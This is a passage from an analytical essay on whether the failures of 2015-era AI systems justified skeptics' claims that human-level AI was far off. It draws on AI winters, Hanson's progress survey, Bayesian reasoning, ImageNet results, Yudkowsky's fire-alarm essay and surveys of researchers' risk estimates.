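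Brittle systems could still make money. By 1986 an expert system called R1, which configured customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year, as Muehlhauser notes. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But older researchers were uneasy, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reports a 1984 panel discussion about the danger that high expectations would end in disaster. The panel called such a collapse in funding and interest an "AI winter".

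The market for Lisp machines, computers specialized for AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and a large US government programme stopped new spending on AI in 1988, according to the chronology *AI winter*. This was AI's second collapse, or "winter", since the American and British governments had cut AI funding in the 1970s after critical official reports. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

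Some researchers tried to fix the brittleness directly. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out a ten-year plan to build a huge store of everyday knowledge, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia states them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. In 2021 Mitchell listed this work among attempts to give machines common sense, and wrote that no one yet knew how to do it.

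A skeptic in 2015 could therefore cite a specific unsolved problem as well as a general record of hype. McCarthy had been asking for programs with common sense since 1958, and George was still naming common sense as the missing piece in 2015, even though researchers had changed their methods and spent a great deal of money in between. Each time the methods changed, an impressive demonstration had led people to expect too much. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) thought they were making the same mistake for the third time.

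### How much the precedents prove

The skeptics oversimplify this history. Expert systems disappointed investors, but few experts had promised that they would soon lead to human-level AI, so the systems' failure is weak evidence about forecasts of it. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow products, and a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

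Opinion was divided even in the first wave. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within twenty years, but 42% thought they would take more than fifty. In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Mitchell quotes this as an example of overconfidence, but Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face customer service.

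The methods also differed. An expert system contained what programmers had typed into it, while a neural network learns from data. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described these as two rival schools, one based on logic and the other on statistics. Hubert's 1965 criticism was about logic-based programs. He wrote that further progress on the hardest tasks would need an entirely different sort of computer, for which the human brain was the only existing model. Neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, so a supporter of deep learning could accept most of what he had said.

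Neural networks had failed too, as a skeptic might point out. The simple ones of the 1950s and 1960s could solve only a limited range of problems, and those of the 1980s and 1990s handled easy examples but not complex ones. But networks of the same general kind succeeded after 2010, with more data and faster chips. This precedent counts against the skeptic, because anyone who had concluded in 1995 that the method was a dead end would have been wrong.

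Two failed waves are also a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After two failures in two attempts, it gives the third attempt a one-in-four chance of success. That is a reason to bet against any particular boom, but it does not justify confidence that human-level AI is centuries away.

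The history is most useful as a warning about demonstrations. If early successes have misled people before, a new one is weak evidence that human-level AI is near. But that isn't a reason to think it is far off. To give one, the skeptic has to show that the systems lack something that will be hard to find.

### What translation programs seemed to lack

Ng's translation argument was strong because it seemed to rule out what is usually suspected when a program does badly, that it has had too few examples. He told Splinter that English-to-Chinese systems had been trained on nearly all the text in the world that exists in both languages. Little was left to add, and this was already far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but the systems still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. "So that says the human's learning algorithm is very different," Ng concluded.

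Ng reasoned that if the systems learned as people do, so much text would have made them superb translators. Because they translated poorly, he concluded that they did not learn as people do. To conclude that human-level AI is far off, one must also assume that a machine has to learn in something like the human way to reach human level, and that researchers will take a long time to discover how. In the interview, Ng asserted that new algorithms were necessary but did not estimate how long it would take to find them.

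The comparison with people is not quite fair either. A student of Chinese already speaks one language and has spent years among the things that words refer to, so counting only parallel text overstates how efficiently the student learns. Lake and colleagues faced the same objection when they compared a network's progress at Frostbite with a person's. Ng's example also does not rule out giving a program a similar head start by training it on text in a single language, which is far more plentiful than parallel text.

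Another possibility was that the networks were too small. In a remark that Mitchell quotes, Hinton said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. The brain has trillions of connections, while the biggest networks at the time had billions. He was sure that "the hardware people will fix that". A network would translate badly if it was too small or if it had the wrong learning algorithm, so nobody could tell from bad translations which explanation was right. Testing Hinton's explanation required a much larger network, which nobody had in 2015.

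Mitchell argues more generally that something important is missing. She calls it a fallacy to think that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any success at a task brings AI closer to the human level. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps toward that level. She wrote six years after the interviews with Ng and LeCun, but her argument builds on Dreyfus's objection and on observations from the 1980s, which any skeptic in 2015 could have used.

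One of these observations is that tasks which are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. Machines mastered chess before they could walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. According to Mitchell, this is because people are largely unconscious of their most complex abilities, such as seeing and moving, and so underestimate how complex they are. Brooks notes that we also judge other people's general ability from how they perform a particular task, but the same inference would be wrong for a chess program.

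Mitchell also says that networks learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle had learned such a shortcut. If networks rely on shortcuts, test scores can rise for years while general ability hardly improves.

This shows only that narrow success need not lead to general intelligence. Mitchell herself reported that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and more data would lead to real understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing". Bengio later found that greater scale had produced abilities he had thought would need new ideas.

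Even if essential ideas were still missing in 2015, human-level AI could have been either near or far off. According to an article that Muehlhauser tracked down, McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

The wait for human-level AI depends on how many ideas are missing and whether researchers can look for them at the same time. Suppose five ideas are missing and each takes ten years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every year. If each idea depends on the one before, the average wait is fifty years. If researchers can look for all five at once, it is about 23 years. In 2015 no one knew how many ideas were missing, how long each would take to find, or in what order they had to come. The missing ideas were a good reason to doubt that human-level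 AI would arrive within a few years, but not to put it centuries away.

### Twenty years of progress, extrapolated

Past progress offered a way to estimate how far off human-level AI was. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he began in 2012 and updated until 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked people with long experience in AI subfields how far their own subfield had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He also asked whether progress had sped up. Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, told people to judge the subfield as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because researchers who look back can always redefine a field around its successes.

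If a subfield covers a share f of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, then

years left = 20 × (1 − f) / f

The table applies this formula to the answers for particular subfields that Hanson had collected by early January 2015.

| Subfield | Respondent | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | under 1% | over 1,980 | not given |
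| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | under 1% | over 1,980 | faster |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 | none |
| Early vision in humans | Timothy Meese | 5% | 380 | slower |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 | none |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | 180 | slower |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 | not given |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | already past human level | 0 | not given |

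Hanson and a few others who worked on probability in AI estimated that their area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, "at current rates of progress".

Of the skeptics' arguments, this one made the best use of what practitioners knew. A researcher who has spent twenty years on analogical reasoning knows a lot about what programs can and can't do with analogies, but much less about when AI as a whole will match people. The method uses researchers' knowledge of their own specialties to calculate when that will happen.

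The result clashed with surveys that asked AI researchers directly when human-level AI would arrive. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that their answers put it only thirty or forty years away. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow subfields or from researchers who were hard to impress. Hanson, however, thought the direct answers were unreliable. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI timelines, he said that people gave much later dates when asked when most workers would lose their jobs than when asked when computers could do almost everything. He took this as a sign that people answer abstract questions about the distant future badly.

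But a percentage of the way to human-level ability is also abstract, and nobody can measure it directly. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) calls the survey small and informal. The respondents were people Hanson happened to meet at conferences and other events, and one of them, Meese, studied human vision rather than AI. The choice of subfields matters even more, since the answers in the table range from zero to about two thousand years. If human-level AI needs every subfield to reach human level, it will arrive only when the slowest one does. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* notes that a few subfields might be enough, in which case human-level AI would arrive sooner, and that some necessary subfields might not exist yet.

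The calculation is most sensitive to the assumption of constant speed. Suppose progress has been steady until now but then begins to double in speed every D years. If R is the number of years left at the old speed, the wait becomes

years left = D × log₂(1 + 0.69 × R / D)

Even a moderate acceleration would greatly shorten a long forecast. A subfield with 380 years left at its current speed would take 76 years if the speed doubled every twenty years, and 48 years if it doubled every ten.

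Hanson had some evidence that progress was not accelerating. Computers became enormously faster between 1992 and 2012, yet most of the people he asked had noticed no acceleration in their fields, so faster machines alone were evidently not enough to produce it. The forecast could still fail if researchers found a method that made better use of computing power, or if the field gained much more money and many more people. Hanson's first answers date from 2012, the year a deep-learning system won the ImageNet contest. The next three people he asked after January 2015 all reported recent acceleration. David Kelley saw it in data analysis over the previous two or three years, and Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault saw it in language and robotics over the previous five.

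In 2019 Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, so a sudden arrival was unlikely. If AI instead depended on one discovery with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of making that discovery would be about one in 200 each year, or almost 10% over twenty years.

This makes it hard to combine his argument with the one about a missing ingredient. If the field lacks one essential idea, it may advance suddenly once someone finds it, and the slow progress of the past is little help in predicting when that will happen. But there is no such idea to find if progress is always gradual. A skeptic could reply that hundreds of small ideas are missing, but we couldn't tell how many are left from one failure, such as poor translation from English to Chinese.

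## Why might current failures say little about future progress?

The skeptics of 2015 could point to real failures and had some reason to think these would be hard to fix. The main objection to their argument is that AI systems would probably have been brittle in 2015 even if human-level AI had been only twenty years away. If so, the failures were weak evidence of how far away it was.

### How far brittleness should move a forecast

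A piece of evidence is strong if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratio, which is one of these probabilities divided by the other, measures this strength. Suppose that somebody in 2015 gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 25 years, and then learns that the best AI systems are brittle. Let a be the probability of brittle systems in 2015 if human-level AI does arrive by 2040, and b their probability if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

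new estimate = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

Both sides can agree that b is close to 1, since today's systems would almost certainly be brittle if human-level AI were far away. In the table, b is 0.99 and a varies.

| Probability of brittle systems in 2015 if human-level AI arrives by 2040 (a) | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19.3% |
| 0.50 | 11.2% |
| 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.0% |

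Brittleness barely lowers the estimate if a is 0.95 and nearly halves it if a is 0.50. To lower the estimate from 20% to 1%, a person has to believe that the systems of 2015 would almost certainly have been robust if human-level AI were coming by 2040.

The case for a high figure is that early versions of a technology usually work badly, and 25 years is a long time in computing. Around 1990, neural networks could handle easy examples but not complex ones. By 2015, they made fewer errors than a person in the ImageNet contest. The failures in 1990 were what one would expect to see 25 years before a success.

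A skeptic can defend a lower figure by arguing that AI must pass through recognizable stages long before it reaches human level. Bengio told Popular Science that researchers were far from building a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. If machines need several decades to get from mouse-level to human-level intelligence, the lack of mouse-level AI in 2015 is strong evidence against human-level AI by 2040. But this argument depends on a theory about the order in which machines gain abilities, and they had mastered chess before many things that a child finds easy.

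The answer also depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the original 20% covers the next two years and the other 19 cover the years after that. Brittle systems would be very surprising if human-level AI were two years away, so their probability might be 0.10 in that case and 0.95 if human-level AI arrives later in the 25 years. The chance of arrival within two years then falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the chance within 25 years falls only from 20% to 18.6%. The state of the technology therefore gave good support to Etzioni's remark that nobody responsible expected true AI within five or ten years, but very little to Feigenbaum's "eons".

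All these calculations assume that the person chose the 20% without knowing about the brittleness. Most of the people who gave the warnings knew about it. Hawking called existing AI primitive, and Bostrom expected progress to look slow and harmless until late. Someone whose estimate already accounts for brittleness should not lower it again when an expert points out the same problem.

But practitioners also knew about specific failures. Ng, for example, knew that translation programs were still poor after training on nearly all the bilingual text in the world. A specific failure like this can be stronger evidence than general brittleness if it would be surprising in a field close to success. The skeptics needed to argue that it would be surprising, but they rarely did so in the interviews.

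### Falling error rates

Brittleness describes how capable AI was by 2015. A forecast also needs to account for how fast AI was improving, which deep-learning researchers had seen first-hand. The next table gives the lowest error rate in the ImageNet contest each year. The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), by the winners, He, Zhang and colleagues.

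| Year | Winning team | Error rate | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 47% |

(The Toronto team reached the better-known figure of 15.3% with extra training images.) Between 2011 and 2015, the error rate halved about every 17 months. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014.

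The researchers who saw networks fail were often the ones improving them. Hinton belonged to the Toronto team, and LeCun to a New York University team that scored 14.2% in 2013. Christian Szegedy was on the Google team that won in 2014, a year after he and his colleagues published the first adversarial examples. These researchers could truthfully tell a reporter either that networks were easy to fool or that they had become four times as accurate in three years. In the 2015 interviews, the skeptics mostly talked about failures, though Etzioni wanted evidence about the rate of progress.

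In February 2015, the same month Splinter published its interview with Ng, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an ImageNet error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. The paper warned against concluding that machines now recognized objects better than people in general. The human figure came from one trained person who labelled 1,500 pictures. Many of that person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's 120 kinds of dog, or from forgetting that a category was available.

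A falling error rate is also hard to use for predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability. It measures progress on one test, and the same networks still failed on adversarial examples, so a forecaster who extrapolated from different tests would get different dates.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought the fears about AI were a kind of religious myth, made a more general objection. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded to the belief that science would soon understand the brain because knowledge was growing exponentially. He replied that travellers who are accelerating still can't know when they will arrive if they don't know how far they have to go. This is a good answer to anyone who inferred from ImageNet that human-level AI was near, but it counts equally against Ng and Feigenbaum, because a forecast of centuries also requires an estimate of how much progress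 is still needed.

The people most worried about AI did not necessarily rely on extrapolation either. In November 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, replied to Lanier and other contributors to the same discussion. It denied thinking that AI progress was "exponential". A person could accept that no one knew how far off advanced AI was and still worry, because it might be close.

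### Three reasons for doubt

The best-known version of the objection is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky had read many articles in which heads of AI laboratories explained why artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) was decades away, and he found three reasons in them: the writers did not know how to build it with existing methods, they knew how much hard work it took to get even modest results, and they saw how stupid AI systems still were because they worked with them every day.

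All three observations appear in interviews with Ng and Bengio. Yudkowsky did not dispute them, but argued that researchers would make the same observations whether human-level AI was fifty years away or two. This implies a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning the observations barely favor either timeline.

On the first reason, he wrote that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether someone will work it out soon or much later. To judge that human-level AI is decades away, a researcher would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and people seldom know this until they have nearly finished. He added that the date of an invention depends on the best-informed people in the field. An average researcher, or a leading one outside the right project, may be years behind them without realizing it.

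His answer to the second reason was that tools improve. In an informal Twitter poll, he had asked how many years earlier the whole field could do only what a single graduate student could now do in a week with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. He did not know the respondents' qualifications, but he thought the answer was about right. He also pointed out that companies pay leading researchers to work on what is still difficult, so their work will feel difficult however fast the field is moving.

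The winning ImageNet entry of 2015 is a good example of a tool that removed a difficulty. Researchers had found that, beyond a certain depth, adding layers made a network worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. When He and colleagues trained an ordinary network with 34 layers, its first guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for one with 18. They then added shortcuts that carry the input x of a few layers around those layers and add it to their output F(x):

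output = F(x) + x

If the layers have nothing useful to add, training only has to push their output, F(x), towards zero, and the input passes through unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.0%, although the network was no larger. The best earlier systems had between 16 and 30 layers, and the team could now train one with 152. In January 2015, a researcher could correctly say that very deep networks were almost impossible to train, but by December this was no longer true.

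Other difficulties, such as adversarial examples, have lasted much longer. Experience may help a practitioner tell a persistent problem from one that a clever trick will solve. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the mere complaint that the work is hard, but not an argument that a particular problem will stay hard.

His third reason was the least convincing. He suggested that researchers would stop finding AI stupid only when it could talk and reason as well as they could, and by then human-level AI would already exist. But machines can become less stupid gradually, and the people who work with them every day are well placed to notice.

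Daily work may also affect how researchers interpret warnings about AI. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) suggested that people who associate "AI" with their job testing edge-detection algorithms, which find outlines in pictures, will be tempted to mistake Bostrom and Hawking for technophobes afraid of an evil robot uprising. If so, a researcher can be right about the technology but respond to a claim that Bostrom and Hawking did not make.

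### A question about the next two years

Yudkowsky also described testing how well leading researchers could forecast. At a conference, he heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that human-level AI was very far off, although two panellists stayed quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident no one could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was confident that accuracy on Winograd schemas, recently 50–60%, would not reach 80% or 90% in that time.

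A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program is given one of the two sentences and chooses between the two nouns, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 because he thought a machine would need common sense to pass it.

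The panellist confidently ruled out this level for two years and was right, but a system reached it about a year after the deadline. According to Yudkowsky's essay, the two years had about one year left in October 2017, so they ended around October 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance in a 2016 contest and that the best score was still only 72.5% in May 2019. In November 2019 another system reached 90.1%.

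(The record of the years in between is less clear. Yudkowsky mentioned a paper from soon after the conference that reached 70%, but the list does not include it, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original examples, 57.1%, to 2018.)

The victory meant less than Levesque had hoped. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had developed the test with him, concluded that a program can solve Winograd schemas without common sense. Several researchers had warned them of this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of them that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

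Yudkowsky himself gave a reason why this keeps happening. People are unsure how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He wrote that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, we learned something about progress in AI but also that chess was easier than it looked. This supports the skeptic's case, because a series of such milestones will usually make AI seem further along than it is.

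The panel's silence is also weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thought. He concluded that most of the panellists had no real model of progress, since anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two. But he had asked for the *least* impressive thing that would be impossible, and experts should be most unsure about such borderline cases. The panellists could have named plenty of more clearly impossible things, such as a robot that runs a hospital. An expert who is unsure which modest advances will come within two years may still know that some much larger ones won't come within ten.

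Still, the exchange shows that the audience learned little from the panel's general agreement. The panelists could all agree that human-level AI was far off without saying what they expected to see in the meantime, so they ran no risk of soon being proved wrong.

### Rutherford, Wright and Fermi

Critics of the skeptics often cite examples from physics and flight to show that experts can miss an invention that is close. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". MIT Technology Review recounts that less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others.

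Yudkowsky added two examples of people who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, three years before he ran the first reactor, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that no one could sustain a chain reaction in uranium.

Some of these stories are less dramatic in detail. Szilard had an idea in 1933, not a machine, and he did not see the reaction he needed in uranium until March 1939. Rutherford was nine years ahead of the first reactor. Fermi allowed a 10% chance that he was wrong, and someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. (He and Szilard also disagreed about how cautious to be in the face of such a chance, which is a separate question.)

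Selection bias is a more serious problem. People remember these forecasts because they failed so badly, and forget the many experts who correctly said that something was decades away. Yudkowsky admitted that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, those who expected human-level systems to take more than fifty years were right.

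The examples include only inventions that did arrive, so they can't show that experts who say "decades" are usually wrong. That would require a list of all such forecasts. But the objection to the skeptics needs only an estimate of a, the probability that things look hopeless when success is near, and for that it is right to consider only inventions that arrived. Correct forecasts of long delays bear on b, the probability that things look hopeless when success is far off, which everyone already puts close to 1.

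Even so, the cases of Rutherford, Wright and Fermi are not a fair sample of inventions that arrived. To estimate a, someone would have to list the major inventions, famous and obscure, and check how often the leading experts of the day had seen them coming. Two of the best-informed people in the world saw no way forward two or three years before they succeeded, so a can't be close to zero. But without such a list, we can't tell whether it is 0.5 or 0.95.

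A forecast of fifty years can be sound even if it is made just before a breakthrough. Suppose a discovery has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The average wait is then fifty years, and it stays at fifty until the discovery comes, so a perfect forecaster would still say "fifty years" the day before. But the same forecaster would put the chance of the discovery coming within 25 years at about 40%. Anyone who thought of human-level AI this way could say that it was probably decades off, but would also have to admit that it might well arrive within a working lifetime.

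Flight and the chain reaction fit this pattern unusually well because each has a sharp threshold; a pile of uranium, for example, either sustains a reaction or doesn't. If human-level AI depends on many separate advances, the expected wait shrinks with each one, and insiders should see some of them happen.

### Whether the evidence would change in time

Yudkowsky argued that no event would act as a fire alarm for AI, letting everyone know that they could respond without looking foolish. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. He also argued that after each AI breakthrough, people would still not know how many more were needed to reach human-level AI. He expected leading researchers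 to keep saying that it was far away until it was very close.

Katja Grace, who had compared Hanson's estimates with surveys of AI researchers, wrote a long reply to the essay for AI Impacts (Grace 2021). She strongly agreed with about half of it and accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people react too slowly. But she denied that people need an alarm, or usually get one. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though a real fire alarm was ringing.

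In her account, groups become worried gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thought concern about the ozone layer grew this way. A few scientists investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for their hypothesis. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. She saw the same process in AI, where a worried person could already point to programs that wrote code or to surveys in which researchers themselves saw a small chance of disaster.

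The disagreement affects how we should judge someone who was skeptical in 2015. If Yudkowsky was right that things look much the same until the end, waiting for the systems to become less brittle was a bad plan, because the change would come too late. If Grace was right, a researcher could reasonably be doubtful in 2015, provided he kept watching and was ready to change his mind. Bengio later changed his mind. His case proves little about researchers in general, but Yudkowsky thought such revisions would hardly ever happen before the end.

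Grace's picture still doesn't support inferring a distant date from brittleness. It implies that how the failures change from year to year is much more informative than the fact that they exist.

### When a practitioner's intuition deserves trust

Besides argument, reporters such as Sofge relied on the assumption that people who work with a technology develop a feeling for where it is going. Psychologists have studied when such feelings are reliable. The most useful account here is by Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had expected to disagree because Klein admired the intuition of experienced professionals and Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment.

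Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuitive expertise requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and a person who has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse. Neonatal intensive care nurses recognized dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers and experts who make long-range political forecasts do not meet these conditions. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the political experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

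Training a neural network meets both conditions quite well. A researcher changes a setting, waits hours or days, and gets an error rate. After a few hundred repetitions, she has a good sense of what a network can learn and where it is likely to fail. So when Bengio or LeCun said that the systems of 2015 lacked common sense, their judgment deserved trust.

Forecasts of human-level AI meet neither condition. In a thirty-year career, a researcher can make and check only three ten-year forecasts, one after another. Most researchers will retire before a fifty-year forecast can be checked, and nobody lives long enough to check one that spans centuries. Even when the date arrives, the result may be unclear, because people disagree about what counts as human-level. It is also doubtful whether progress over decades is regular enough to learn from.

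Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Auditors may be very good at checking accounts and poor at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback about the short term and little about the long term, because success at the first makes them overconfident about the second. They can't detect this overconfidence from how sure they feel, since a baseless intuition can seem just as convincing as a sound one.

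Some practitioners recognized that they could not see far ahead, as LeCun did when he compared research to driving in fog. Ng admitted that he could not predict the breakthrough he was hoping for, which is hard to reconcile with his talk of hundreds or thousands of years.

A skeptic can fairly answer that this research is about intuition, whereas Ng and others gave reasons. The strength of Ng's argument from translation depends on its premises, not on who makes it, and knowledge of networks may well help a person find the right premises. But the research does undermine Sofge's advice to trust researchers' forecasts because they build the systems.

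This doesn't favor the people who warned about AI risk either. Musk, Hawking and Gates had no more feedback on decade-long forecasts than LeCun did, and they had less experience with the systems. Kahneman and Klein found that where experts can't develop good intuition, simple formulas often do somewhat better than they do, because a formula applies even a weak pattern consistently. Hanson used a similar approach. He asked researchers only about progress they had seen, then calculated a date for human-level AI from their answers.

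## Was brittleness the real reason for the skepticism?

Sofge and other reporters assumed that deep-learning researchers doubted AI risk because of what they knew about their systems, rather than because of money, reputation or habit. Whether the reporters were right doesn't affect whether the skeptics' arguments were sound, since people can believe something for a weak reason and find a strong one later. But it matters to anyone who was reassured simply by hearing that Ng and LeCun were unworried. Outsiders could learn much more from the two researchers' confidence if it came from their research than if it came from something else.

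Interviews can't directly show why researchers were skeptical. But if brittleness was the reason, people who knew the same systems should have reached similar conclusions about the risk, and skeptics should have grown more worried as the failures became rarer.

### Researchers who knew the systems and worried

In May 2015, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Sofge, Splinter and Naam with his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. The list includes ten living researchers, as well as Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

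Several of them worked as closely with the technology as anyone the reporters had quoted. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, which built the Atari player. He ended his doctoral thesis by comparing superintelligence to absolute power, and he and his co-founders signed the open letter of January 2015. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the world's most advanced neural networks, called concern about AI risk reasonable. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, told a conference that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, warned that capable machines with the wrong goals might end the human species.

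Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that experience with brittle systems made researchers skeptical, because his own laboratory experience made him take superhuman AI more seriously. He wrote that he had taken it very seriously since 2006 and that it might come within 20 to 30 years. One of his reasons was the "incredible recent progress" in computer vision and robotics, the fields he worked in.

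Alexander chose these people because they had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superhuman AI, and he kept only the most prestigious. His list therefore doesn't show how common their views were in the field. It also mixes people who were worried about AI with people who only expected it to surpass us soon. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as our heirs. Still, a few counterexamples are enough to refute Sofge's claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried.

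Researchers also disagreed about what the systems lacked. In 2015 Ng and George each named ideas that were still missing. That same year Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Khatchadourian of The New Yorker that he no longer saw the "gaping holes" he had seen 25 years earlier. He said researchers did not know how to fit the pieces together, but it was not obvious to him that any were missing.

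Murray Shanahan appears both on Alexander's list and in Hanson's survey. According to the estimate he gave Hanson, his subfield, knowledge representation, had another 180 years to go at its past rate of progress. Shanahan did not treat this slow progress as a reason to dismiss superintelligence. He was writing a book about how quickly it might follow human-level AI and what people should do to prepare.

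Alexander agreed with the skeptics that AI was nowhere near human level and that there was no obvious path to it. He wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed too. So the two camps agreed on the facts that the skeptics cited.

People can share all their evidence and still disagree if they start from different estimates. Suppose that, before considering the state of the technology, one researcher gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 25 years and another gives it 50%. Both think today's systems are half as likely to be brittle if human-level AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Taking brittleness into account lowers the first researcher's estimate to about 2.6% and the second's to about 33%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they would still publicly disagree about whether to worry.

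The skeptics may therefore have reasoned honestly from their systems' failures. But those failures can't explain their skepticism, because other experts saw the same failures and still worried. The experts disagreed because they held different beliefs about intelligence, the pace of research or the behavior of future machines.

### What researchers at large thought

Alexander and the reporters had each chosen whom to cite. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

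The median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, which AI Impacts published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to. Still, the typical respondent thought such an outcome was unlikely but did not rule it out.

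AI systems improved enormously between 2016 and 2023, and respondents came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their median estimate of the danger did not change. It would probably have changed if they had based it on the failures of existing systems, but they were asked to assume that human-level AI had arrived, which makes those failures hardly relevant. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority did rise, from about half to 70%. Brittleness seems to have affected how urgent the problem looked more than how dangerous researchers thought advanced AI would be.

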